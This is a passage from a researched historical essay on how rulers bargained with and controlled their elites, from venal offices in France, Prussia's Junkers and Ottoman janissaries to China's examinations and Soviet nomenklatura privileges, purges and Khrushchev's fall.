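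Louis later weakened the office-holders without abolishing their posts. He sold new offices that competed with the old ones and made judges lend him more money. He also relied on intendants, royal commissioners whom he could dismiss at will because they had not bought their positions. In 1771 his successor, Louis XV, abolished the offices of the Paris judges, but Louis XVI restored them in 1774. The revolutionaries abolished the sale of offices in 1789 and promised to compensate the owners, but paid them largely in paper money that soon lost its value.

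The judges had no troops, yet for well over a century the crown could not simply take back their posts. This supports Mushtaq Khan's view that organisation can give an elite power without weapons. Louis XIV's approach suggests that reducing the value of a privilege is safer for a ruler than cancelling it.

### Service in Prussia and Russia

In Brandenburg, the core of what became Prussia, the ruler Frederick William made an explicit bargain with his landed nobles, the Junkers. In 1653 their assembly granted him 530,000 thalers over six years for an army. In return he confirmed their privileges, including their authority over the peasants on their estates. He kept the army after the grant ran out and used it to help collect taxes without the assembly's consent. His grandson, King Frederick William I, filled the officer corps with Junkers' sons.

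The Junkers lost their say over taxes and war but kept their estates, and their sons gained careers. Some historians doubt that the agreement of 1653 changed much, since the nobles already had most of the powers it confirmed. If so, the ruler got the start of his army in return for a promise not to interfere.

In Russia, Peter the Great required nobles to serve the state for life. His Table of Ranks (1722) sorted posts in the army, civil service and court into fourteen grades. A commoner who reached the lowest officer's rank, or the eighth grade of the civil service, became a hereditary noble. The tsar now controlled the system that determined rank, and he could recruit from outside the old families.

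The nobles spent the next forty years freeing themselves from this duty. Empress Anna limited service to 25 years in 1736, and Peter III ended the obligation in 1762. A few months later the guards regiments, whose officers were mostly nobles, overthrew him in favour of his wife, Catherine the Great. He had offended them by making peace with Prussia and imposing Prussian drill. The nobles had little reason to defend him for ending compulsory service, because Catherine was unlikely to take such a popular privilege away. This fits selectorate theory, which predicts that a benefit gives people little reason to defend a ruler if they would keep it under his successor.

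### Slave soldiers

Many Muslim rulers tried to avoid relying on local nobles for their armies. They bought boys from outside the Muslim lands and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, who had no local families or estates.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but European kings later ruled longer. They attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings raised soldiers through their nobles, who could demand limits on royal power in return. Sultans with mamluk armies did not need local notables, who therefore had little to bargain with. The rulers who had to share power ended up safer, which fits Boix and Svolik's argument that councils prevent needless rebellions. However, the evidence is a correlation across two regions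 that also differed in other ways, such as their rules of succession.

Slave soldiers often turned on the rulers they served. In 861 Turkish troops murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq, and within nine years they had deposed or killed three of his successors. In Egypt, mamluks overthrew the ruling dynasty in 1250 and governed until 1517.

Egypt's mamluks also wanted to provide for their children. Officers lived on the tax income from land the state assigned them, and this income was supposed to return to the state when they died or lost their posts. Many got around the rule by turning land into religious endowments that their descendants managed. The lost revenue left the sultanate more vulnerable to invasion.

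Ottoman sultans had a similar experience with the janissaries, infantrymen originally recruited by taking boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans. Early janissaries could not normally marry, which was meant to keep them loyal to the sultan alone. By the seventeenth century they were marrying, enrolling their sons and running shops. They killed Osman II in 1622 after rumours that he planned to replace them, and helped depose Selim III in 1807 after he built a separate, European-style army.

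Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826. He had spent much of the previous eighteen years putting loyal men in command, strengthening the artillery and winning over religious leaders. When the janissaries mutinied against his new troops, his gunners shelled their barracks. He succeeded because he had built another armed force before openly challenging them.

### Officials chosen by examination

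China's emperors filled much of their government with men who had passed written examinations on the Confucian classics. Officials had long nominated the candidates, but an edict of 622 opened the examinations to most men. *Life in the Examination Hell* gives the usual view that the system was meant to counter the great families. Wang and Yang, in *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*, doubt that anyone designed it for that purpose. Chinese chronicles record fierce arguments over other reforms, but no surviving source from the period mentions a debate about the edict. Wang and Yang think the aristocracy did not resist because the change looked small at the time.

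The examinations became much harder for powerful families to control. Starting in the Song dynasty (960–1279), clerks hid candidates' names and copied out their papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Wang and Yang collected records of 2,441 chief ministers to see how well such families kept their position.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers whose fathers had held office | 60–80% (7th century) | under 20% (1644–1911) |
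| Ministers with at least one son in office | about 49% (before 1200) | 5.6% (after the 16th century) |
| Candidates who passed the first stage | 5 in 10 (1009) | 1 in 200 (1275) |

The records of ordinary officials are uneven, so part of the fall in ministers' sons may reflect missing names. But Wang and Yang found the same decline when they counted only sons who became ministers themselves, whose records are better. Family still helped, as 2.14 per cent of officials' sons who had passed the highest examination reached the top grade, compared with 1.38 per cent of the other men who had passed it.

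Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, argue that the civil service examination system kept emperors in power by preventing officials from building a power base independent of the throne. They studied 12,752 candidates from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), using a candidate's number of wives as a rough measure of his family's wealth, though it might also reflect his age. Family background made no clear difference at the first two levels of the exams, but candidates from wealthier families tended to do worse at the highest level. Huang and Yang suggest that the examiners may have deliberately held back candidates from rich families.

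The examinations also gave the emperor a large pool of possible replacements, thousands of educated men who could do an official's job. In selectorate theory, such a pool lets a ruler keep his supporters loyal with smaller rewards.

Wang and Yang tested whether this made rulers safer, using data on 4,119 rulers of 112 states across Europe and Asia between the first and eighteenth centuries. On average, rulers who held at least one examination reigned 4.8 years longer, and those who held at least one parliament 4.9 years longer. Both groups were also less likely to lose power by force.

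This comparison is biased because rulers who last longer have more chances to hold an examination. If a state holds examinations every three years, a ruler who falls after one year has about a one in three chance of having held one, while a ruler who lasts ten years has almost certainly done so. Rulers who held examinations would therefore seem to last longer even if the examinations had no effect. Huang and Yang partly avoid this problem by measuring the scale of the system, and they still find that larger examination systems went with longer reigns.

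Other explanations are possible. Yuhua Wang's *Sons and Lovers* (2018), a study of more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe, points to marriage and inheritance customs. Over 80 per cent of Chinese emperors had at least one son, according to Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, and they could often choose the ablest as heir. Strong rule may also have come before the examinations. In a model by Jia, Roland and Xie, a ruler with more absolute power has more reason to treat elites and ordinary people equally. The trend itself is disputed, as one study found no long-run change in the length of Chinese reigns, according to an anonymous online comparison of the research, *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*.

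It's also unclear how much the examinations did to remove the old aristocracy. A rebellion in the late ninth century killed much of it, and later emperors built a new elite. Wang and Yang reply that aristocratic birth had already lost most of its value in winning office. If the killing mattered more, the examinations are better evidence of how to stop a nobility from re-forming than of how to defeat one.

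### Which replacements made new demands

Rulers often chose slaves, foreigners or eunuchs to serve them because such people had no powerful families behind them. But this did not keep them obedient once they commanded troops near the palace. In the later part of the Tang dynasty (618–907), eunuchs commanded the palace army and repeatedly decided who took the throne, and coups overthrew five of the period's twelve emperors. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would have the same reason to worry about the engineers who controlled the machines.

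Examination officials were less dangerous because few of them commanded troops and the emperor could move them from post to post. Ninth-century emperors appointed civilian officials to govern provinces where generals had become too independent, and Wang and Yang think an examination degree helped to show loyalty. The examinations tested knowledge of the classics more than skill in government, so emperors gave up some competence for loyalty, a familiar trade-off.

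These officials still made demands, but about taxes. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a summary of Yuhua Wang's book, describes how local families used sons who had passed the examinations to lobby for more autonomy and resist higher central taxes. Emperors gained power over individual officials while the state's control over society weakened, so an emperor could dismiss any official and still fail to collect the taxes he wanted.

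Educated families also expected the examinations to continue. When the government abolished them in 1905, many would-be officials lost the career they had prepared for. Wang and Yang cite research by Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia, who found that the abolition contributed directly to the uprisings against the dynasty in the following years.

The Junkers supplied Prussia's officers for two centuries without deposing a king, which makes them a difficult case for any rule that armed elites overthrow their rulers. This may be because the kings let them keep their estates and local powers, but the kings also commanded the army closely themselves. Meeting the Junkers' demands still cost the state money. Many of them paid little or no land tax on their estates until 1861, and the government compensated them when it ended the exemption.

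## Privileges and hidden payments in the Soviet planned economy

Soviet officials had no property like the estates of Prussia's Junkers or the offices of France's judges, which kings found hard to take back. By the early 1930s the state owned the factories, the land and most of the shops, and it told the collective farms what to deliver. Its leaders could have tried to keep every rent for themselves, but they went on sharing rents with officials, giving them access to things that ordinary people could not buy and leaving them in charge of supplies that other people needed.

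### Privileges that came with the job

The party controlled appointments to important jobs through the nomenklatura, lists of posts that nobody could fill without its approval. Each party committee had its own list. The Central Committee in Moscow approved ministers, ambassadors and regional party secretaries, while a district committee approved people such as collective-farm chairmen. When a post fell vacant, party staff checked the candidates' files and the committee made the choice. A ministry or a one-candidate election then made the appointment official. Russians came to use "nomenklatura" for the office-holders too.

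Most privileges depended on the post a person held. In *Growth of Elite Soviet System Also Gives Perks to Its Privileged* (1975), the journalist David Lascelles described how senior people received "gold roubles" to spend in special shops with imported goods and better food. Several thousand households received the "Kremlin ration", and the newspaper *Pravda* had a special shop on its premises. Ministries and party offices also ran closed canteens, where staff ate well and cheaply.

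Officials had better flats than other people and could use dachas, or country houses. The Health Ministry ran separate clinics for them that had no queues. Senior party workers received free holiday vouchers worth up to 300 roubles, more than two months' average pay. The most favoured had a car with a driver, and others used state vehicles for private trips, as the historian Lewis Siegelbaum notes on the website Rorotoko. Under Stalin, senior officials also received secret envelopes of cash on top of their salaries, and paid no tax or party dues on it. His successors stopped the envelopes in the 1950s.

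These privileges were worth more than a high salary, because the law left rich people little to do with their money. Speculation was a crime, and investing in property or jewellery was nearly impossible. But officials could not save up clinic visits or leave the Kremlin ration to their children, so a minister who lost his post had little to fall back on.

Mervyn Matthews's *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978) draws on interviews with émigrés and Soviet legal documents. His first count of the privileged, which Lascelles reported, covered everyone earning more than 400 roubles a month, about three times the average wage. He could take this threshold from the censors, who banned any mention of higher salaries. He estimated that about 255,000 people, or one in every thousand citizens, earned more than this. Some 95,000 were party officials, 60,000 worked for the state, the trade unions or the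 party's youth league, and 53,000 were academics, doctors, lawyers, journalists and artists. The rest included managers, military officers, diplomats and the security police.

Salary is an imperfect measure of privilege. According to the blog Nintil, the economist Abram Bergson pointed out that counting all income, including from second jobs and private work, could raise the share of employees above the threshold from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. Some of those added were dentists who earned money from private patients but were not on the party's lists. Neither count would include a modestly paid official who had a good shop in his building.

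### What income figures leave out

On paper, Soviet incomes were fairly equal. The best-paid tenth received 25 per cent of all income in 1991, the Soviet Union's last year, and 48 per cent in 1996, according to Quartz. The main attempt to build a long-run series on inequality, by Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, covers 1905 to 2016 (Harrison 2020, *Soviet and Russian Inequality*). Cold War researchers had found Soviet inequality hard to measure. Peter Wiles, one of these researchers, compared the salaries of the top and bottom tenths and judged the Soviet Union only slightly more equal than Britain.

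In a series based on money incomes, two people on 400 roubles count as equals, even if only one of them can use a special shop. If 0.2 per cent of people each received privileges worth six times the average income, counting those privileges would add only 1.2 per cent to the country's total income and raise the top tenth's share from 25 to about 26 per cent. So the privileges of such a small group can't explain much of the jump in that share after 1991, though they could triple a minister's standard of living. The figure of six times the average income is a guess, because few of these privileges had a price at which anyone could legally buy them.

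### Who got a car in 1933

The best evidence on why Soviet leaders granted favours comes from requests for cars and trucks. Vehicles were scarce and their official price was low, so permission to buy one was a valuable privilege. Most vehicles went to ministries and regions under quarterly plans, but a commission of three, led by the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, also answered individual requests. In principle anyone could apply, and by 1940 these grants accounted for more than 30 per cent of vehicle allocations.

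In *Commissars and cars*, Lazarev and Gregory (2003) found 557 requests for vehicles from 1933 in the state archives, 92 per cent of the surviving civilian ones. Most came from organisations such as local governments, enterprises, newspapers and research institutes. Famous writers also asked for cars, saying they would help them collect material for their books. An assistant sorted the petitions, usually underlining the petitioner's name and the number of vehicles, and often passed on none of the detailed calculations. Of the 557 petitions, 381 failed completely.

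Lazarev and Gregory compared two explanations of the commission's choices. If it wanted to raise output, it should have favoured important industries, large enterprises, and petitioners with sound economic arguments or the planners' support. If it was buying loyalty, it should have favoured the party, the police, celebrities, and people with friends in the leadership.

The second explanation fitted much better. Being a celebrity, having a top leader's support and signing in one's own name all raised the chance of success. An address in Moscow also helped, though this effect disappeared when Lazarev and Gregory left out the celebrities and people with top-level backing. Economic arguments and support from the planners did not help. Petitioners who mentioned their right or ability to pay did worse.

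| Who asked | Share of planned allocations | Share of individual requests | Share of individual grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.9% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Research institutes | 0.0% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Police and other control agencies | 6.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Transport and communications | 4.2% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Timber and small-scale industry | 2.0% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Heavy industry | 17.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

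People who promised to struggle for socialism also did worse, perhaps because real insiders had no need to make such promises. Two cases illustrate the advantage of being an insider. A youth delegation from Poltava, in Ukraine, spent two weeks in Moscow seeking support and went home with only a promise. The news agency TASS, in Moscow, was refused at first, but a month later it learned that new cars had arrived, wrote again and got them.

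The commission also seems to have cared more about giving something than about how much it gave. In Lazarev and Gregory's model, the loyalty it gains from a petitioner is proportional to

(vehicles granted / vehicles requested)^θ

They estimate θ at about 0.1. If ten equally important petitioners each ask for ten vehicles and the commission has only ten, giving all ten to one petitioner earns 1 unit of loyalty, while giving one to each earns 0.79 units per petitioner, or 7.9 in total. The estimate is imprecise, since it is clearly different from zero in only one of their three statistical tests.

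Lazarev and Gregory's statistical models explain refusals better than grants. One version correctly identifies 75 per cent of the refused petitions but only 59 per cent of the granted ones. They compare the process to a lottery that only some petitioners could enter. They think the commission avoided rules on purpose, because people who got a car by right would have no reason to be grateful to anyone.

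The study has limits. Lazarev and Gregory treat 1933 as a relatively mild interval between two periods of coercion, though it was also a year of famine. Nobody measured whether the recipients became more loyal. The powerful ministries seldom sent individual requests because they got their vehicles through the plan. It gave 45 per cent to agriculture and 18 per cent to heavy industry, which looks like an attempt to raise output. Lazarev and Gregory found that the leaders usually favoured politically useful people when they had a free choice. They suspect the same political bias in the planned allocations, but their data can't show it.

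### The party's own income

The party controlled appointments, but it also had to raise money. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, its treasurer, Dmitri Krupin, told regional officials in April 1948 that the Central Committee would stop paying their bills and that they would have to rely on members' dues and profits from party publishing.

The government owned the regional publishing houses, but the party collected their profits. The accountants were probably party members, so Krupin told officials to bypass the managers and arrange with the accountants for the profits to go to the party. *Pravda*'s share of party revenue rose from 2 per cent in the 1940s to 17 per cent in the 1960s.

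The army paid for much of this. Soldiers supplied about 60 per cent of members' dues in 1943, and after the war their dues still made up at least 20 per cent of party revenue, about twice their share of the membership. *Secret Public Finance* (Belova and Lazarev 2008), a study of the party's accounts from 1938 to 1965, also identifies the army and the large cities as the party's main donors. This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory that rulers pay the people who could use force against them, but officers had high salaries, and their dues may only have returned part of what the state had paid them.

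Local party bosses also took money for themselves. Some extorted it from enterprises and local governments and disguised it as prizes. For instance, a state bank branch would reward them for helping it meet its financial plan. They took these risks because cash could still buy food in the markets and luxuries in the state shops.

### Ministries as fiefdoms

A Soviet minister owned none of his factories, but he often decided who received their products, and the leaders found it hard to check his decisions. Lazarev and Gregory (2001), in *The Wheels of A Command Economy*, studied the drafts and complaints behind the quarterly plans and found that ministries acted much like owners. In early 1933 the Ministry of Heavy Industry asked for 40,000 vehicles, the whole output planned for the quarter, and then cut its request to 16,000. When it was allowed to draft the distribution plan for the third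 quarter of 1934, it assigned itself 51 per cent of the vehicles, but the leaders gave it 12 per cent.

Ministries and state companies resisted giving up what they had. In January 1933 the government ordered a public transport company, SoiuzTrans, to hand over 63 trucks to the Ministry of Water Transport. Six months later the ministry had received none, because SoiuzTrans had hidden them in local organisations. When inspectors proposed a single pool for badly used vehicles in Moscow, the organisations that would have lost theirs, led by Gosplan, the state planning commission, blocked the plan.

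Inspectors in Moscow found that at least 18 of 113 organisations were using vehicles meant for enterprises elsewhere, for purposes such as earning cash. Trucks could also be bought with grain, and some organisations bought the papers of scrapped vehicles to register new ones built from spare parts. Stalingrad region began 1933 with 2,000 registered vehicles, and during the year local organisations reported 500 beyond repair and 220 "lost".

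Lazarev and Gregory call the result a "nested dictatorship", in which each official treated those below him as the leaders treated him. Molotov and his colleagues sometimes visited enterprises to see the facts for themselves, but the managers they met later wrote to remind them of what they had promised.

Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages Under Socialism*, explain why officials might want goods to be scarce. The state took nearly all of an industry's profits, so its managers and the ministry had little to gain from earning them. But during a shortage, buyers would pay bribes on top of the official price, and that money would not go to the treasury.

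Suppose that people would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one unit fewer for each rouble on the price. The official price is 20 roubles, so they want 80 units. If the factories make 80, nobody has to pay a bribe. If the factories make 40, buyers will pay up to 60 roubles, and the officials can collect a bribe of 40 on each unit, or 1,600 in all, which is the most they can get at any level of output. If the government then raises the official price to 40 to reduce the shortage, the officials do best by cutting output to 30, which brings them 900 and leaves people with fewer goods than before.

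Harrison and Kim (2001), in *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy*, reject part of this explanation. The model implies that producers wanted low official prices, but archival researchers had found them constantly pushing prices up and had found none asking for a lower price. Producers wanted higher prices because the state set most production targets in roubles. A factory with a target of 1,000 roubles had to make 100 lamps at 10 roubles each, but only 80 if it could pass off a slightly altered lamp as a new model priced at 12.50.

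Harrison and Kim also doubt that the hidden money was mainly for private use. Even loyal managers needed it to reward workers, pay agents who hunted for supplies, and buy materials from shops. In their model, managers who corruptly obtain extra resources produce more and cheat less on prices, so planners had a reason to tolerate them. This is good evidence against the idea that officials created shortages by asking for low prices. Shleifer and Vishny's more general point still holds, since people earned income by controlling scarce products they did not own.

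### Did planning strengthen the ruler?

On one view, planning gave the leaders unusual power over their elite because they could take back any privilege. An official who wanted a flat or a car had to keep the goodwill of the people above him. In February 1933 the Politburo gave 525 of the 550 cars planned for the quarter to a single commission that monitored the harvest. When production fell far short in 1932, the leaders protected a few favoured organisations and met only 1 or 2 per cent of the requests from the least important.

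The opposite view is that planning spread rents among thousands of officials and made the leaders depend on them. The leaders needed officials to tell them where the trucks were, and those officials could lie. Molotov and his colleagues often could not tell which of two ministries deserved a disputed vehicle, so they gave each side something. They could have banned local officials from requisitioning vehicles on their own authority, as the planners urged, but chose not to.

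Both views are partly right, because the leaders had more power over individual officials than over the jobs those officials did. Molotov could dismiss a minister, who would then lose his flat, clinic and car, but the successor would have the same trucks to hide and the same reasons to exaggerate his needs. Replacing people therefore made officials more obedient without giving the leaders control of the ministries' supplies. How much more obedient officials became depended on how secure they felt in their posts, which changed greatly between Stalin's time and Brezhnev's.

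Gifts secured loyalty less well than posts did. Lazarev and Gregory point out that a gift does nothing to stop its recipient from joining a rival, and that this mattered little in 1933 only because Stalin's group had no serious rival. They also argue that favouring loyal petitioners over productive ones weakened the economy and eventually the leaders' own power. They infer this from one year's vehicle allocations, and other features of planning did far more damage to Soviet output.

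Officials could not sell their privileges or leave them to their children, so they had a reason to want property they owned outright. The Hoover Institution's article reports that from the mid-1960s the party put its surplus into an emergency fund, which grew four times as fast as the state's revenue. The article traces the wealth of many newly rich Russian families with party connections to this fund and other party assets, though nobody has yet shown how the money reached these families. When hardliners tried to restore central control in August 1991, the army did not support the party, even though its officers had paid party dues for decades.

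## Soviet leaders and their officials, from the Great Terror to Brezhnev

A Soviet official's privileges came with his post, so he needed assurance that the leader would let him keep it. Nobody had that assurance under Stalin, whose police shot many of the country's most senior officials in 1937 and 1938. By the 1970s most officials could expect to stay in office into old age. Moscow had also lost much of its control over what they did, and historians disagree about how closely the two changes are connected.

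### Stalin's attack on the party elite

In 1934 the party congress elected 139 full and candidate members to the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally chose the party's leaders. Khrushchev told the 1956 congress (*Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*) that the police had arrested and shot 98 of them, or 70 per cent, and had arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 congress.

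Few of these people had opposed Stalin. In a party vote in 1927 the opposition won about 4,000 votes, against 724,000 for the leadership. By 1930 Stalin had removed the opposition's leaders from the Politburo, and he had spent the 1920s filling the Central Committee with his followers and their followers, according to Rigby (1983). Stalin attacked the organisation that had put him in power, which should have been far more dangerous than what Peru's General Velasco did, since Velasco spared his own backers.

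Some of the victims may not have been Stalin's own people, however. The historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk think that the party secretaries who ran the Soviet regions in the early 1930s were only partly his appointees, according to *Рецензия на книгу* (Apal'kov, 2025), a review of the Russian edition of their book. These secretaries obeyed Stalin but kept an older habit of collective leadership. The men who had replaced them by 1939 had no experience of collective leadership and were completely devoted to him.

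Khlevniuk argues that Stalin directed the terror himself to destroy anyone who might help an enemy in the coming war. J. Arch Getty thinks Stalin had less control, and that regional secretaries pressed for mass arrests in 1937 partly because they feared the contested elections that a new constitution had promised.

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) gives figures that bear on this dispute. In July 1937 the NKVD, the security police, limited how many people each region could shoot or imprison, and invited requests for higher limits. Most victims of this operation were ordinary citizens.

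| | Executions | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases the Politburo approved | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases the NKVD approved alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Sentences passed | 386,798 | 380,599 |

Overall, the figures fit Khlevniuk's view better than Getty's. The NKVD approved more than a third of the permitted executions without the Politburo, which fits Getty's view. But the Politburo's own increases nearly tripled the original limit on executions, and Stalin ended the operation with a single decree in November 1938. Moscow also refused some requests. The police in Western Siberia proposed to shoot 10,924 people, but their first limit was 5,000.

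### Why kill loyal officials?

Gregory and his co-authors also explain why a rational dictator might kill people who are no threat to him. In their model, a revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. The dictator removes people whom the secret police mark as enemies until the share of real enemies is low enough to prevent a successful revolt. The police sometimes mark the wrong people, so some of those removed are harmless.

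They wrote the model for mass repression and left out the purge of Stalin's rivals, but the same reasoning can apply to an elite. Suppose 20 of 100 officials are disloyal, and a plot can succeed if more than a tenth of those in office are disloyal. These are the approximate results:

| Police judgements that are correct | Officials marked as enemies | Officials the ruler must remove | Loyal officials among them |
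|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| 90% | 26 | 17 | 5 |
| 70% | 38 | 37 | 24 |

With poor information, the ruler removes more than three times as many people, and most of them are loyal. Stalin seems to have reasoned similarly. He reportedly said the goal was achieved even if only 5 per cent of those killed were real enemies.

The model also implies that the police will convict a larger share of the people they arrest when their information is worse or when there are more enemies. The police shot or imprisoned about a third of those they arrested in 1930 and 85 per cent in 1937. This fits the model, but nobody can measure how many enemies Stalin had or how secure he was. Gregory and colleagues infer both largely from his words and actions. They describe him in one place as more secure in 1937 than in 1930, and in another as highly insecure in 1937. The model predicts that a more secure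 dictator will kill fewer people, so the explanation depends heavily on which description is right.

### Why officials did not stop him

By 1937 the Politburo had stopped holding formal meetings, and small groups that Stalin chose made the decisions. His colleagues therefore had no regular occasion to compare what they knew. In Boix and Svolik's model, such occasions are an important protection for a ruler's allies.

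Stalin also made officials take part in the Terror. On 3 July 1937 he told regional party secretaries to report within five days how many people they proposed to shoot and deport. Robert Eikhe was the party secretary in Western Siberia when the arrests there began. The police arrested him in April 1938 and tortured him into signing a confession. He wrote to Stalin to say the confession was false, and the police shot him in February 1940.

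Even Stalin's closest colleagues could not protect their families. When the police arrested the brother of Stalin's deputy Lazar Kaganovich, Kaganovich said it was none of his business.

Khrushchev told the 1956 congress that most Politburo members could not have intervened in a later purge, the Leningrad affair, because they did not know all the circumstances. This excuse is weaker for 1937, when Molotov often attended the meetings at which Stalin and the NKVD's chief, Nikolai Yezhov, prepared the mass arrests. Khrushchev also had reason to play down what Stalin's colleagues knew, since he had run the party in Moscow and then in Ukraine during the terror.

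The purge created openings for younger people, which gave them a reason to accept it. Of the Central Committee members elected in 1934, 83 per cent lost their seats in 1939, according to *The Soviet Elite, 1917–1991*, an online collection of data. In selectorate theory's terms, Stalin showed that he could replace almost anyone from a large pool of candidates. Many of the new officials held powerful posts until the 1980s.

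### Regional secretaries recover

Officials regained some security even before Stalin died in 1953. During the war against Germany, regional secretaries received wider powers and were replaced less often, and most of them kept these gains after it. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk call the most powerful of them "substate dictators", because each ran his region much as a dictator runs a country. Kokosalakis (2023), in *Substate Dictatorship*, describes how such a secretary might make a subordinate dependent by promoting him far beyond his experience, or collect compromising material on him.

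The police also generally needed the party's consent to arrest an official, so a secretary could protect his own people. But he had to be careful with the directors of large factories, who could appeal directly to Moscow, and with the local security chief. Lower officials could also make trouble at party elections for a secretary who treated them harshly.

Ministers also gained some autonomy. In their earlier book *Cold Peace*, Gorlizki and Khlevniuk describe how Stalin's deputies met regularly without him to run the economy. He left them much of the routine business but could still have any of them killed. In the Leningrad affair of 1949–50 he had Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, shot on fabricated charges. Officials in general were much safer than in 1937, but those closest to Stalin were still in danger.

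The pattern did not hold in Moldavia. Apal'kov cites research by Igor Casu that found the head of the security police, rather than the party secretary, was the dominant figure there after the war.

### Khrushchev and the ministries

Stalin's successors had his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, shot in 1953, and after that no member of the top leadership was killed in a power struggle. Khrushchev therefore had to win officials' support by other means, and in 1957 he used the ministries' factories to do so.

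Khrushchev's reform abolished most industrial ministries and gave their enterprises to 105 regional economic councils (Markevich and Zhuravskaya 2011, *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions*). Regional party secretaries benefited most, because they could now choose factory directors without consulting a ministry. Khrushchev said he wanted to overcome the ministries' narrow interests, but the reform also transferred control of enterprises from one part of the elite to another.

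In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to dismiss Khrushchev. Its leaders included Molotov, Kaganovich and Georgy Malenkov. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could remove him, and its members, many of them regional secretaries, kept him in office. The threat to the ministries only partly explains the attempt. Khrushchev had also exposed Stalin's crimes, in which his opponents were deeply involved.

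The regional secretaries had already received their share of the factories, so, as in the divide-and-rule model, they didn't have to trust Khrushchev's promises. Afterwards he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put Malenkov in charge of a power station. This was humane, but it also made opposing a leader less dangerous.

### What the secretaries did with the factories

Khrushchev told regional secretaries that he would promote energetic leaders and weed out slackers. Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested whether he did, using the careers of 237 regional leaders in Russia between 1951 and 1967. During the reform, an extra four percentage points of industrial growth in a year raised a secretary's chance of promotion by about five points and lowered his chance of demotion by about the same amount. These are large effects, since the average yearly chance was about 5 per cent for promotion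 and 6 per cent for demotion. Before and after the reform, growth made no clear difference to either.

Secretaries had a strong reason to look good, and sometimes did so at their neighbours' expense. Investment without Moscow's authorisation doubled. In 1960 the region of Tataria refused to cooperate with Bashkiria on oil fields along their border, which raised Bashkiria's costs. The reform seems to have increased growth only in the 45 per cent of regions with the most varied economies, where factories depended less on supplies from other regions.

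Some secretaries falsified their results. In 1959 the secretary of Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries in a year. To meet the target, officials slaughtered dairy cattle and bought animals from other regions. The secretary killed himself when the fraud came out. Khrushchev dismissed many local leaders in the early 1960s in response to this and other frauds.

### Did threatened fiefdoms bring him down?

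In September 1962 Khrushchev merged the economic councils into larger ones, most of which covered several regions. Later that year he split the party organisation in 43 of Russia's 73 regions into one half for industry and another for agriculture. The existing secretaries lost much of their power to new men, but they kept the Central Committee seats to which a congress had elected them in 1961, so they could still vote against Khrushchev. The new secretaries had no seats, so he had promoted men who could not support him there.

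In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues, led by Leonid Brezhnev, removed him with the Central Committee's approval. Within days Brezhnev set about reuniting the regional party organisations, and in November the Central Committee approved the reunification, which Chotiner (1985) examines in *Dismantling an Innovation*. The old secretaries got back their full powers. Brezhnev reversed the split first and quickly, which suggests that it had lost Khrushchev the support that saved him in 1957.

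Other evidence suggests that the regional secretaries were not simply defending their fiefdoms. In September 1965 Brezhnev took the factories away from every regional secretary by restoring the industrial ministries. He had planned this since October 1964, and the secretaries did not try to overthrow him. If control of industry had been their main concern, they would have had more reason to resist Brezhnev than Khrushchev. They seem to have accepted the loss in return for undivided regions and safer jobs. They also no longer had to worry that poor industrial growth would end their careers.

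Job security may therefore explain more. A party rule of 1961 required at least a quarter of the Central Committee, and larger shares of lower committees, to be replaced at each regular election. Yet Markevich and Zhuravskaya's figures show no surge in dismissals. Regional leaders lost rank in 6.3 per cent of cases a year during the reform, the same as from 1951 to 1967. But their count treats a move to a job of similar rank as no change, and it would not show the fear that the new rule caused.

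Markevich and Zhuravskaya take the link between the split and Khrushchev's fall from other historians and do not test it. A direct test would compare how Central Committee members from split and unsplit regions behaved in October 1964, but the committee approved his removal without a debate. Some of the organisers, including the head of the security police, ran no region and had other reasons to act. Khrushchev's economic record also gave them arguments against him. Industrial growth was about 2.6 percentage points a year lower where he had split the party. The threat to regional secretaries is probably a better explanation for why so few people defended him than for why the plot began.

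### Brezhnev's stability of cadres

Brezhnev promised officials "trust in cadres", which in practice meant leaving them in their jobs, and the party dropped its compulsory turnover rule in 1966. In 1976 only 20 per cent of Central Committee members failed to win re-election, the lowest figure in Soviet history. Nearly half of the committee's members in 1981 had also belonged to it in 1966, according to Country Studies. The party enlarged the committee from 287 to 319 members in 1981, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Soviet party congress ends with status quo holding firm*. The new seats let Brezhnev promote people without dismissing others.

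The average age of the Politburo rose from 55 in 1966 to 68 in 1982. In the republics, too, leaders stayed for decades. Kazakhstan had eight party leaders in the eleven years after Stalin's death, and then Dinmukhamed Kunaev held the post for 22 years. According to the blog Window on Eurasia (2022), Emil Pain, a Moscow specialist on ethnic politics, claims that Brezhnev had won the regional leaders' support against Khrushchev by promising them something they all wanted.

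The CIA concluded that officials had more political and personal security under Brezhnev than any of them could remember, and that he had treated none of the important interest groups badly. Selectorate theory implies that a leader can keep such secure officials loyal with fewer rewards, but he loses the threat of dismissal, his main way of making them carry out his plans.

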